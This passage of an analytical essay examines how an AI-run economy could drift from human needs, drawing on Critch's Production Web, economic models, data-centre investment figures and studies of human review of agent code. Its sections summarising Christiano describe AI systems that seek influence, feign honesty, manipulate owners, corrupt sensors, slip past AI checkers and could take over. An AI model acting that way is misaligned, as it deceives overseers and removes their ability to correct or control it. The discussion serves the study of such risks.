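For a long time people benefit from this, because the companies sell them plenty of cheap goods. These goods also make the companies hard to sue, since the main test in the story's competition law is whether consumers are worse off. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are working against human survival, people depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies then gradually use up the farmland, the drinking water and finally the oxygen.

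Critch tells the story in three versions. In one, software replaces managers first, and in another, engineers. In the third, banks automate and keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster and the stricter ones relax theirs. All three end the same way because competition rewards whoever produces more and faster. Critch compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant, who get there even if one of them wanders off for a while. Correcting a single company or AI system would therefore change little.

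The story doesn't clearly explain why production becomes an end in itself. A company whose AI agents were loyal to its shareholders would automate just as quickly and join the same network, but it would pay out its profits, and the shareholders could spend them. Critch describes the companies' real objectives as "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from training, so the agents in the story are already somewhat misaligned. In a version with more faithful agents, one board after another could tell its AI manager to stop checking decisions with people, because the checks take time and rivals have dropped them. Every manager would be following orders, but every company would serve its owners slightly less well. It's much harder to see how this alone would lead companies to use up the oxygen their own shareholders breathe.

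### Who would buy the output

Contrary to a common objection, an economy without human customers could still have sales and grow. GDP measures final demand, which is spending on consumption and investment, and leaves out inputs that firms use up in making other goods. A dollar a mine invests in a robot it will use for years counts the same as a dollar a household spends on a car. Alexander's two companies would therefore have a GDP of their own, which would include every new robot without separately counting the steel used to make it. If they built 10% more robots each year, their GDP would grow by 10% a year with no consumption.

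Suppose an economy spends 70 on consumption and 30 on investment. If consumption stays at 70 and investment grows by 10% a year, total spending reaches about 272 after 20 years. People are only as well off as they were at the start, even though total spending has grown by about 5% a year on average, because all the growth was in investment. Consumption has fallen from 70% of the total to 26%.

Machine firms can trade heavily with each other and still serve people. Firms already buy much of what they need from other firms, as a baker buys flour. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two people whose AI assistants both try to book the same holiday accommodation. One assistant gives way in return for payment in a currency made for agents, then spends the money on something else its user wants. Agents could make billions of such deals without any person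 taking part, all on somebody's behalf. The share of trade that takes place between machines is therefore a poor measure of whether the economy still serves people, which depends on how much of final demand goes to things they want.

Investment also has to be financed from income that its recipients don't spend on themselves. Edhan and Hellman use "breakaway" for the point where machine income alone can finance further automation. They find that automation can strengthen this self-financing even when it lowers total output, provided it moves enough income from workers to machine owners and the owners save more of it than workers would. But even after breakaway, owners might prefer to spend their machine income on houses rather than on more machines.

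### When everything goes back into production

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the extreme case in the 1930s. His model economy has a fixed list of processes, each of which turns certain amounts of some goods into certain amounts of others over one period. If A lists the inputs of every process, B lists the outputs, and x gives the scale at which each process runs, the economy can grow by a factor α per period when xB ≥ αxA. This means that this period's output of every good must cover the inputs needed to run every process at α times the scale next period. Von Neumann proved that there is a highest possible α, and that in equilibrium the interest rate equals this maximum growth rate.

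Suppose that in Alexander's loop a mining robot lasts one year and produces six tonnes of steel, and a factory needs another year to turn four tonnes of steel into a new robot. One robot then leads to one and a half robots two years later, so the loop grows by about 22% a year. If people take one tonne out of every six for their own use, the remaining five tonnes make one and a quarter robots, and growth falls to about 12% a year. After 20 years, the loop that gives people nothing is 58 times its original size, and the one that gives them steel is about nine times its original size. The first loop would easily outcompete the second, but the people supplied by the second would also get about nine times as much steel as they did at the start.

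The model treats people much like machines. Workers are part of the production processes, which use up food and other necessities, and all income above those necessities is reinvested. If robots do the work, the modeller can remove the workers and their food and the mathematics still holds, so an economy with no consumers is at least consistent.

The model's assumptions limit how far its results apply to a real economy. In the model, any process runs equally efficiently at any scale, natural resources such as land and ore never run out, and techniques never change. Most importantly, nobody with a claim on the output ever consumes any of it, and nothing in the model explains why owners would behave this way. Once natural resources are scarce, the closed loop can't keep growing at 22%, and it starts to compete with people for the resources that are left.

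### Where the money ends up

While von Neumann's model tracks goods, *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tracks money, which makes it possible to ask what happens when people and machine firms trade with each other, but unevenly.

The simplest version has two groups, people and machine firms, and a fixed amount of money. In each round, people spend a fraction p of their money on machine firms and the rest among themselves, and machine firms spend a fraction q of theirs on people. Each group's share of the money stops changing when the two flows are equal. If people hold a share W, this happens when pW = q(1 − W), so W = q/(p + q).

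Suppose people spend 60% of their money at machine firms, and machine firms spend 5% of theirs on people. People's long-run share of the money is then 0.05/0.65, or about 8%. If people start with all the money, their share quickly falls to 40% after one round of spending, 19% after two and 12% after three. If machine firms also pay half their receipts to human owners as dividends, 55% of the firms' money goes to people, and people's long-run share rises to about 48%. Without those dividends, halving the share people spend at machine firms would raise their long-run share only from 8% to 14%.

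People could have a small share of the money without being poor. If machine firms raised total output twentyfold and prices fell accordingly, people with 8% of the money could buy about 60% more than when they had all of it.

Cai and colleagues then let each side choose its spending to maximize its long-run benefit per round. They find that the sides trade only if each gets at least twice as much benefit from a dollar spent on the other's goods as from a dollar spent on its own, because a dollar spent on the other side's goods may not come back. If both sides spent everything on each other, each would hold half the money. If one side instead bought only from itself while the other kept buying from it, it would end up with all the money. Trading therefore leaves a side with half the money it could have had, so each dollar it spends must bring at least twice the benefit to make up for the loss.

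People gain from buying machine goods only if those goods are at least 1 + 1/q times as good as human goods, where q is the share of machine firms' spending that goes to people. If machine firms spend all their money on people, their goods need to be only twice as good. At a q of 0.55 they must be about 2.8 times as good, and at 0.05 they must be 21 times as good.

The paper's title comes from a version with two humans and two AI agents that are more powerful than the humans. Everyone, including the AIs, gets more for a dollar from an AI than from a human, so the AIs never buy from the humans. Any dollar a human spends on an AI therefore never returns to the humans, and in every equilibrium they stop buying from the AIs too. The two groups live side by side without trading, and people get no benefit from superintelligence.

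That conclusion depends on some strong assumptions, several of which Cai and colleagues plan to relax. The amount of money never grows, and neither side changes its spending habits as it gets richer or poorer. A benefit a thousand years from now counts as much as one today. The most doubtful assumption is that a dollar always buys the same benefit from a given seller. In a real market, if money drained away from people, their wages and prices would fall until machine firms found something worth buying, much as poor countries manage to export to rich ones. (Nothing guarantees that people could live on the wage at which this happened.)

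The model also treats each group's spending as one decision, but people choose individually what to buy. Someone who buys better shoes made by machines gets all the benefit of the shoes and has almost no effect on how much money people have as a group. So even if people would be better off buying from each other, most would probably still buy the machine-made shoes.

*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026), a sequel by some of the same researchers, considers people who value the present more than the future. In one example, two humans and an AI pass around a single unit of wealth. The first human gets a benefit of 100 from buying the AI's services and only 5 from buying the second human's. But the AI gets 1,000 from serving itself and at most 30 from buying a human's services, so it never passes the wealth back. If the humans buy from each other, the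 first gets 5 every second round. She prefers this to a single 100 only if she discounts each round by less than about 2.5%, and otherwise she buys from the AI.

Yang and colleagues also model two traps in which using AI is helpful now but harmful later. In the first, a worker earns 15 by handing a training task to AI and 10 by doing it herself, but doing it herself gives her a 30% chance of becoming highly skilled, and only a highly skilled worker can earn 100 on a novel task. She does best by handing routine work to AI and doing the training tasks herself. In the second, a firm's senior workers have AI to help them and don't need juniors. The firm should hire juniors anyway, because the seniors will eventually leave and nobody outside the firm has their knowledge. The numbers are illustrative. The worker's case also depends on AI being nearly useless at novel tasks, which fits poorly with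 the paper's mention of AI agents that quickly solve mathematical conjectures. If people did fall into these traps, they would have less to sell to machine firms, and q would fall.

### Two economies on one planet

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe a less extreme kind of separation, in which AI systems control their own income but respect human property. Managers might give them this control to stay competitive, or the AI systems might take it. People and AI systems then each build up their own machines and computing power. Growiec and colleagues expect the AI economy to grow rapidly and become increasingly self-contained, while the human economy barely grows and its share of the world's capital shrinks towards zero. Inequality among people might even fall, because the enormous fortunes would belong to machines.

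They point out that whether the income from capital goes to foreigners or to AI systems makes no difference to a country's people, who cannot spend it in either case.

Growiec and colleagues mostly assume, rather than derive, that people's share shrinks. Human labour becomes negligible next to AI labour in their model. But people can also own capital, so their share shrinks only if they save less than the AI systems or earn lower returns.

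Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the word "permeability" for how much the markets where AI agents trade and the rest of the economy can affect each other. They expect an agent economy to emerge by accident as people adopt the technology, rather than by design, and to be highly permeable, which in practice would mean AI agents taking part in the ordinary economy. No single company or government decides how permeable it is, so changing the permeability requires many parties to act together. If only one bank refuses to deal with agents, for example, the agents can use another.

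Tomašev and colleagues worry mainly that a crash among AI agents could spill over into people's jobs and savings. Such a crash could resemble the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices collapsed within minutes. Researchers commonly blame that crash on automated trading. One precaution would be to give agents their own currency and supervise its exchange for ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues don't recommend sealing the agent economy off entirely, since it would then be of no use to anyone.

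This advice is hard to reconcile with Critch's warning, because in the Production Web companies escape human oversight by switching to separate digital currencies. The difficulty arises because permeability covers several things. People would want little financial trouble to spread from the agent economy to their own, but they would also want their spending to have a strong effect on what agents produce. A separate currency also wouldn't separate physical resources, since agents that never use dollars could still use the same rivers, power stations and land as people.

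### How people could become poorer

If people could withdraw and trade with each other, as the humans do in the model by Cai and colleagues, a machine economy would leave them no worse off, because they would still have the same farms, workshops and skills. This works only if they keep the land and energy that their own economy needs, and Growiec and colleagues warn that the human and machine economies may come into conflict over land, energy and minerals.

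This can happen without anyone breaking the law. A farmer who rents a field can pay at most what the crops will earn. If a solar farm that powers AI agents would earn ten times as much on the same field, the landlord will rent it to the solar company, and food will become a little more expensive for everyone, including people who have never used AI. Renters lose the most, while a family that owns its house and a few fields can turn the solar company down, or sell and live on the proceeds.

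Cheaper machine-made goods work in the other direction, so the outcome depends on what households buy. Suppose a household spends 30% of its budget on things that depend heavily on land and energy, such as rent, food and heating, and 70% on everything else. Automation halves the price of everything else. If land- and energy-heavy goods double in price, the household's old shopping basket costs 5% less. If they triple in price, it costs 25% more, and a household whose income hasn't risen is poorer in absolute terms despite the cheaper machine-made goods. Poor households would suffer first, since they usually spend a larger share of their budgets on rent, food and heating.

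People and machines can produce more energy but not more land, although taller buildings and better farming let them get more use from the land there is. If power companies can build as fast as machine demand grows, the price of energy may rise for some years and then fall again. Critch's ending goes beyond high prices to the loss of oxygen. Nobody owns oxygen, so machine firms would not have to outbid anyone for it, and only law or their own goals would stop them from using it up.

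Electricity costs have already risen in one large American market. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions in which power companies promise to have capacity available. In the July 2024 auction, the general price rose from about $29 to about $270 per megawatt per day, and PJM's independent market monitor named data centres as the main reason. Capacity is only one part of an electricity bill, so households' bills rose by a far smaller percentage. Where a grid has capacity to spare, a new data centre can lower other customers' bills by sharing the cost of power lines.

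### AI investment so far

Investment in the equipment that AI runs on is growing quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts American investment in computers, related equipment and software at about 4% of GDP in 2025, but this category is much broader than data centres. Large technology companies spent more than $275 billion on capital investment in the first three quarters of that year, most of it for data centres. At an annual rate this is a little over 1% of American GDP, though the companies spent part of it abroad.

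Carpinelli and colleagues find that, after subtracting imports, this technology investment contributed about 20% of America's growth over the first nine months of 2025. Much of the equipment comes from abroad, and imports add to the GDP of the country that makes them. In the third quarter, the investment added 0.2 percentage points to growth, while consumer spending added 2.4. Some economists credited the investment with nearly all of America's growth. Jason Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the increase in demand in the first half of the year, but demand includes spending on imports.

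The boom continued in 2026. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*), revised up from a first estimate of 3.4% (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Investment in information processing equipment rose at a rate of 37.4% and consumer spending at 3.8%, while investment in housing fell at a rate of 3.3%, its sixth fall in seven quarters.

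AI investment looks a little like machines outbidding people for houses. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that data centres squeezed out home building. Wiseman blames high mortgage rates instead. The two explanations may overlap, because many economists think AI spending accounts for most of the past year's rise in long-term interest rates. The economist Dean Baker is not sure about that, but *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) gives more direct evidence of crowding out. It mentions widespread reports of businesses that can't find construction workers, which Baker attributes partly to deportations, and notes that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Computer prices, which used to fall, rose at a rate of 13.1%. So AI investment probably competes with households for builders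 and chips, but nobody has measured how many fewer homes have been built as a result.

The investors still expect people to pay in the end, so none of this means that the economy has begun to grow for its own sake. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install and about $200,000 a year to run, and rents for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year. At those prices, it pays for itself within about a year if it is fully used. Some customers are consumers with chatbot subscriptions. Others are businesses, which mostly hope to sell more or cheaper goods to people, or to firms that sell to people. If those sales didn't come, the businesses would cancel, rents would fall, and the owners would be left with chips that become obsolete within a few years.

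Training new models comes closest to a closed loop. When an AI company rents a data centre to train its next system, the national accounts record the spending as research and development, which is a form of investment. The company is in effect buying machine time to make better machines. The financing can also be circular. For example, Amazon has invested in the AI company Anthropic, which runs its models largely on Amazon's cloud. Carpinelli and colleagues know of no data on how data-centre use divides between final customers and other firms, so the size of this loop is uncertain. Human demand also depends partly on the AI boom, since Baker attributes strong consumer spending largely to gains on shares.

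Still, the lenders and shareholders who pay for the training expect customers for the finished model. Machine firms trading with each other could do without those customers only if their owners were content to keep accumulating machines and never exchange them for anything else. Pension funds, which own a good part of these companies, could not accept this because they have to pay pensions.

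## What happens when people cannot check what AI agents produce

Owners and customers can object to bad work only when they can recognise it. A pension fund, for example, can insist on its dividends only if it can tell whether its companies are making a profit. If AI agents did most of the work, people might not understand much of it.

Agents could close thousands of deals before a person had read the first one, and write more code in a day than a team could read in a year. Some of their work would be too complicated for even experts to check. Some mistakes, such as a badly chosen pension plan or a weak foundation, would take years to discover, and by then agents might have repeated them thousands of times.

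Not knowing how a product was made doesn't have to hurt anyone. Few coffee drinkers know how the beans reached the shop, but they can taste the coffee, and a food inspector can test the beans for pesticides. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the same reasoning to AI. People don't need to understand how an agent found a protein's structure or a mathematical proof, as long as they can check the answer. The danger comes from products that spread before anyone can judge them. Their examples include thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause birth defects, and the complex debt securities that banks sold before the crash of 2008.

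Slow feedback is a more serious problem than speed, volume or complexity. A customer can ignore how fast or how complicated production was if she can soon tell whether the result is good. But if she takes financial advice for her old age, she may not find out whether it was good until she is old.

### Christiano's two-part scenario

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but trial and error won't help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick test shows whether he reached the right conclusion. Similarly, it's easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than her real control over resources. Easily measured goals already have an advantage, and machine learning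 increases it by trying enormous numbers of strategies.

People would give AI systems proxies for what they want, and these would work for a while. Profit is a decent measure of benefit to customers while selling good products is the easiest way to earn it. As AI systems got better at optimising for profit, they would eventually find other ways to earn it, such as manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors would hold shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, but they would be owners in name only, because advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded.

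At first people notice such problems and improve the proxies. As the system becomes more complicated, they need AI for this too, and that AI is also pursuing something measurable. Christiano doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed things had gone wrong. People really would get richer for a time, and the goals of AI-run companies might not look much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

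This first part is the problem of the coffee company with uncancellable subscriptions, spread across a whole society. The second part involves AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training selects ways of thinking that score well, and an influence-seeking system would score well because doing good work is a good way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. They could be common, because many different goals lead to seeking influence and few match the intended goal. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might acquire roughly the right goal before it was clever enough to benefit from faking one.

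Once influence-seeking AI systems exist, they are hard to get rid of. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. People could build other AI systems to catch them, but those might also seek influence. Influence-seeking systems would mostly behave well as long as they depended on people. Some might occasionally cause scandals, such as an automated company taking its customers' money and disappearing. But if people dealt with small failures efficiently, they might never see a medium-sized failure that would warn them of a larger one. Then, during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, many systems could fail together and leave people unable to recover. People could also lose control without any visible disaster, if military leaders gave an order and found that the automated army ignored it.

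In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote that people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, but agreed that if they failed, an AI takeover might follow within a year or so. The researcher Carl Shulman answered that the scenario in the first part of the essay wouldn't last, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and reverse most of the manipulation. If they had already lost the power to do that, he argued, they would then lose nearly all control over the future.

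If Shulman is right, the economy is unlikely to spend many decades drifting away from human needs, because people would either correct the drift or quickly lose control. But this assumes that the people who control fairly well-aligned AI want to use it to correct the drift, and a company that earns money from a misleading measure has a reason not to.

### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

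Christiano's scenario leaves open how much work would escape checking. Catalini and colleagues try to model this by comparing two costs for every task.

The cost of having an agent do a task is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so it falls as companies build data centres and collect data. The cost of checking the result is w × t / S, where w is an expert's pay, t is the time a mistake takes to come to light, and S is the expert's experience. Human time limits how far the cost of checking can fall. An error that stops a program from running shows up within milliseconds, while a bad investment may take ten years to show up. Somebody who approves the investment after spending an hour on the proposal remains answerable for all that time and has to be paid accordingly.

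A firm uses an agent for a task when the agent costs less than an expert, and it can afford to check the work when checking costs less than the firm has budgeted for it. A task is safe if it meets both conditions and dangerous if it meets only the first. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. If the shares are 70% and 50%, the gap is 20 percentage points. With enough computing power, the share that agents can do cheaply approaches 100%, so the gap widens unless checking also improves.

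The gap between the share of tasks agents can do and the share people can check can be small even when a lot of work goes unchecked, because the two shares may cover different tasks. For example, if agents can do 60% of tasks and people can check 60%, but only 30% of tasks are in both groups, the gap is zero even though people cannot check half of the tasks agents can do. Catalini and colleagues recognise that the risk comes from unchecked work, and they use the gap as a rough measure of how much there is. The measure becomes accurate when agents can do almost all tasks.

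### Fewer people who know how to check

Experts usually learn their skills by doing junior work. A lawyer who can spot a dangerous clause in a contract learned to do so by reading hundreds of routine ones, and those are the first contracts a firm gives to an AI agent. In the simpler version of the model, experience grows with the time people spend on routine work and practice, and a fraction d of it fades each year, so it settles at (routine work + practice) / d. If people spend 30% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice, and a tenth of their experience fades each year, experience settles at 4. If automation cuts routine work to 10% and practice stays the same, experience settles at 2, and every check costs twice as much.

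The experts who remain also help to replace themselves, because their corrections to an agent's work become training data, and the next agent requires less expert help. An expert who refused to make corrections would gain little, because a competitor would take the paid work instead.

Catalini and colleagues cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where AI mostly replaces work rather than assisting with it. The finding fits the first step of the argument, but it can't show that expertise has fallen, because those young people would have needed years to become experts anyway.

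AI might also train people faster. According to MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), practising with AI could compress years of experience into months. This has a limit, because an agent can learn to do any task that a computer can simulate perfectly. Practice would bring people only up to the frontier of existing knowledge.

The result about checking costs also depends on how experts are paid. In an extension of the model, pay rises faster than experience, so the most experienced people cost more per check even though they work faster. Losing experience then makes checking cheaper, which reverses the original result. Experts' pay would probably rise as they became scarce, which would restore the original result, but the model doesn't account for this.

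### How unchecked work could drain an economy

Catalini and colleagues measure how closely agents follow people's intentions with a number τ between 0 and 1. It changes over time according to

change in τ = (1 − τ)T − τηG

where T is the share of human time that goes into steering and checking agents, G is the measurability gap (counted as zero if it is negative), and η is how strongly the gap pulls agents away from what people want. The first term pushes alignment up, by less and less as it nears 1. The second pushes it down. The two balance at τ = T / (T + ηG).

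The outcome therefore depends heavily on η, whose value is assumed rather than estimated. Suppose people spend a tenth of their time on oversight and the gap is 0.4. If η is 0.1, alignment settles at about 0.71 and agents mostly do what people want. They mostly don't if η is 1, because alignment then settles at 0.2.

Alignment also might not decay in this way at all. A trained model that nobody alters doesn't become less aligned just because nobody checks its work. For the equation to hold, a lack of checking has to cause worse behaviour in some other way. Companies might train new agents on the unchecked output of old ones, which Catalini and colleagues compare to photocopying a photocopy. Agents might keep learning from flawed scores while they work, or take on tasks very unlike those in their training. All of these are plausible, but a single number for a whole economy can't capture how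 often they happen.

The harmful part of the agents' work is what the model calls a leak:

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

L is the total amount of work agents do, and s is the share of it that people verify. With alignment (τ) at 0.9, s at 0.4 and L at 100, the leak is 0.1 × 0.6 × 100, or 6. If L grows to 1,000 and s falls to 0.2, the leak is 0.1 × 0.8 × 1,000, or 80. Most of the increase comes from the growth in work, since the leak would have reached 60 even if s had stayed at 0.4. If alignment had also fallen to 0.8, the leak would be 160.

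Flawed work can pass for good work when people cannot check it. An agent might write software that passes every test but contains a hidden security hole. An AI tutor might please its students by giving them the answers. A fund run by agents might earn steady returns by taking risks that show up only in a crisis.

The leak then enters the equation for the economy's capital stock:

growth in capital = output − consumption − X − wear and tear

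Suppose output is 100, people consume 70, and replacing worn-out equipment takes 20. Without a leak, 10 remains for new capital. A leak of 6 reduces that to 4, and a leak of 15 shrinks the capital stock by 5 a year, although measured output is still 100. Catalini and colleagues call the extreme case a "Hollow Economy", in which activity booms while the surplus available to people shrinks, until the hidden faults appear and many systems fail at once. They regard the flash crash of 2010 and the losses of the property company Zillow as small precedents. The equation does not include a sudden collapse, because it subtracts the leak immediately rather than when the faults appear.

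A growing leak doesn't have to make people poorer, because output may grow faster. The model makes that less likely by counting only verified work as output. In the first example, 40 units of the agents' work are verified, 6 are harmful, and the other 54 do what people want but aren't counted. In the second, 200 are verified, 80 are harmful, and 720 do what people want but aren't counted. This assumption seems too pessimistic, because a correct translation is useful even if nobody checks it. If unchecked work that does what people want were counted, useful work would rise from 94 units to 920 while the leak rose from 6 to 80.

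The more pessimistic conclusion could still be right if a unit of harmful work does much more damage than a unit of good work does good. For example, the damage from one faulty program in a power grid could exceed the benefit of a thousand good ones. The formula doesn't measure this difference, because it gives a bad translation the same weight as a bad control program.

### Using AI to check AI

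If paying people to check AI agents' work is too expensive, firms can have AI systems check it instead. In Catalini and colleagues' model, this makes checking look cheap because its cost falls with the price of computing. But they assume that an AI checker tends to miss the same mistakes that the AI agent makes. They represent this by multiplying the drift in alignment by a factor "much greater than one". The share of work counted as verified then rises while alignment gets worse.

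They don't estimate that factor either, though it can greatly change how many faults remain. Suppose agents produce 50 faulty pieces of work. A checker that misses one fault in ten would leave 5, and a second, independent checker of the same quality would reduce that to an average of 0.5. But if 20 of the 50 look correct to every model of that kind, at least 20 will remain no matter how many copies check the work.

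There are good reasons to expect less overlap than this. Firms can use checkers from different developers, trained on different data, or tell a checker to look for faults instead of asking whether the work seems fine. They can also roughly estimate the shared blind spots by planting faults and counting how many the checker misses, at least for kinds of fault that people already know about. Some checks don't rely on a model's judgement. For example, a small program can verify every step of a formal proof, no matter which AI wrote it.

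AI can also help human checkers without replacing them. An expert who can't read 10,000 lines of code may be able to read the 50 that an AI system has marked as suspicious. Catalini and colleagues favour such tools, which lower the cost of human checking. Christiano is also fairly hopeful, at least about catching the cruder kinds of cheating. An AI system that wanted to corrupt the sensors people rely on would probably leave hints along the way that a weaker AI could recognise. Christiano expects this approach to fail eventually, but quite late.

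AI checkers should also be compared with real human checkers, who miss faults too. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes a position paper in which Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that people pay less attention when an agent keeps asking them to approve its actions. A tired employee who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day may catch fewer faults than a mediocre AI checker, even one with blind spots. The most worrying faults are those that an agent has deliberately hidden, because a checker's record with honest mistakes is weak evidence of how well it would find them.

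### Why firms would use unchecked work

A firm compares the cost of checking with the losses it would suffer itself. Suppose it costs 20 to check a batch of work, and checking prevents an expected loss of 50. Society gains 30 if the firm checks. But if the firm would bear only 30% of the loss and the rest would fall on other people, checking saves the firm 15 and costs it 20. The firm is better off skipping the check, even if its managers know exactly how large the risk is. A law that made it bear 60% of the loss would make checking worthwhile for the firm.

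Checking also benefits competitors. A firm that finds a new kind of fault, or a better way to test for it, pays the full cost, while its competitors learn from the result. If buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, they won't pay more for it, so careful firms lose business to cheaper ones. Catalini and colleagues conclude that firms will check too little unless liability law, compulsory insurance or something similar makes them pay for the harm.

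Managers face a related choice when they don't understand an agent's plan. They can approve it because earlier plans worked out well, or they can reject it. A manager who always rejects such plans gives up any improvements that agents can make but people can't understand. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms run this way to fall behind. Countries may face the same pressure if each cares more about staying ahead of its rivals than about safety.

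Firms have less reason to cut back on checking AI agents' work where mistakes come to light quickly and are expensive for the firm that made them. A bank whose agents send payments to the wrong accounts will find out the same day. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to keep paying for human experts in healthcare, finance and defence, where regulation is strict or failure is expensive for the firm. Checking would decline first where harm is spread thinly over many people or appears years later, and the people harmed in those cases are also the least likely to sue.

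Once people have handed work over to AI agents, taking it back might be hard. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop them from reversing the change. Even if the AI workers always obeyed, people would still depend on them, since a firm that had dismissed its staff years earlier couldn't simply hire them back.

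### How much AI work people still steer and review

Most of the evidence comes from software, where agents already do a large part of the work and leave detailed records. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generates 75% of new code at Google, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers review it. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, developers submit changes as "pull requests", which others can review before the changes become part of a project. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents drafted 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, when they drafted 110 million.

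People still steer much of this work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research and development while humans remain involved. But a person can steer a change by typing one instruction, so the 88% figure doesn't measure how carefully anyone read the result.

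OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 days for every day of human work. At that ratio, even researchers who did nothing but supervise would have had only about 19 minutes for each hour of an agent's work. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, but a large minority succeeded without any intervention. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded. People still set the priorities, and agents did very little high-level planning.

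After dealing with an enormous pull request, Lee Boonstra, an engineer at Google's Office of the CTO, wrote in April that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it (Boonstra 2026). An employee quoted in 404 Media's *Google employees internally share memes about how its AI sucks* also complained about delays in human review. According to the article, nobody understands AI-generated code because nobody wrote it.

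*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering managers in America and Europe. Forty-five percent called review the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones, and 14% had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing them. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in finding that review was a bottleneck. It had less obvious reason to exaggerate how often agents review their own work, where shared blind spots would matter most.

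Evidence that agents make people careless is weaker. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. The developers' reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same happened among 228 developers in projects without agents, so the agents in their projects probably weren't the cause. Developers who worked with agents even tested their code slightly more. AI could still have contributed to the decline in both groups, for example if developers in the other projects used AI tools that left no trace in the records.

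Agents' code does need more repairs than human code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) compared 6,774 agent-written pull requests that projects had accepted with 5,044 human ones from the same projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The agent that wrote the original change also wrote 69.6% of the fixes to agents' work. This is encouraging, since agents can evidently repair many of their own mistakes. But somebody or something had to find those mistakes first, and these figures don't include the hidden faults that make up the leak.

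There is much less evidence outside software. A working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied more than 20 companies in four groups of industries and reported in April 2026. In the AI applications the group examined, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand, according to EconoTimes. The group found no consistent change in the skills these jobs required. That finding does not clearly support the fear that supervisors are losing their expertise, but people who learned their jobs before the AI arrived would be the last to lose it.

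## What principal–agent problems in firms say about the claim

People already delegate work that they can't fully check, which economists call a principal–agent problem. Someone who owns a few shares in a supermarket chain knows almost nothing about what its managers do, but she usually gets her dividend. If managers who know far more than their shareholders still take only a modest amount for themselves, perhaps AI agents would too.

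### How delegation goes wrong in firms

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that ownership and control had become separate in large American companies. Thousands of shareholders owned each company, but managers with few shares of their own ran it. No small shareholder had much reason to watch the managers, because someone who owns a thousandth of a company and spends a week studying its accounts gets only a thousandth of the benefit.

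Michael Jensen and William Meckling analysed what this costs in a 1976 paper. A manager who owns the whole company pays for every unnecessary company car herself. Once she has sold 90% of the shares, each car costs her only a tenth of its price, so she will probably buy more. Jensen and Meckling identified three agency costs, which Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) list in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The principal spends money on monitoring. The delegate spends money on bonding, which means restricting her own conduct, for example by accepting limits on what she may buy. The residual loss is the value that delegation still destroys despite both. Sensible owners stop increasing their spending on monitoring when another dollar would save less than a dollar, so some loss remains even in a well-run company.

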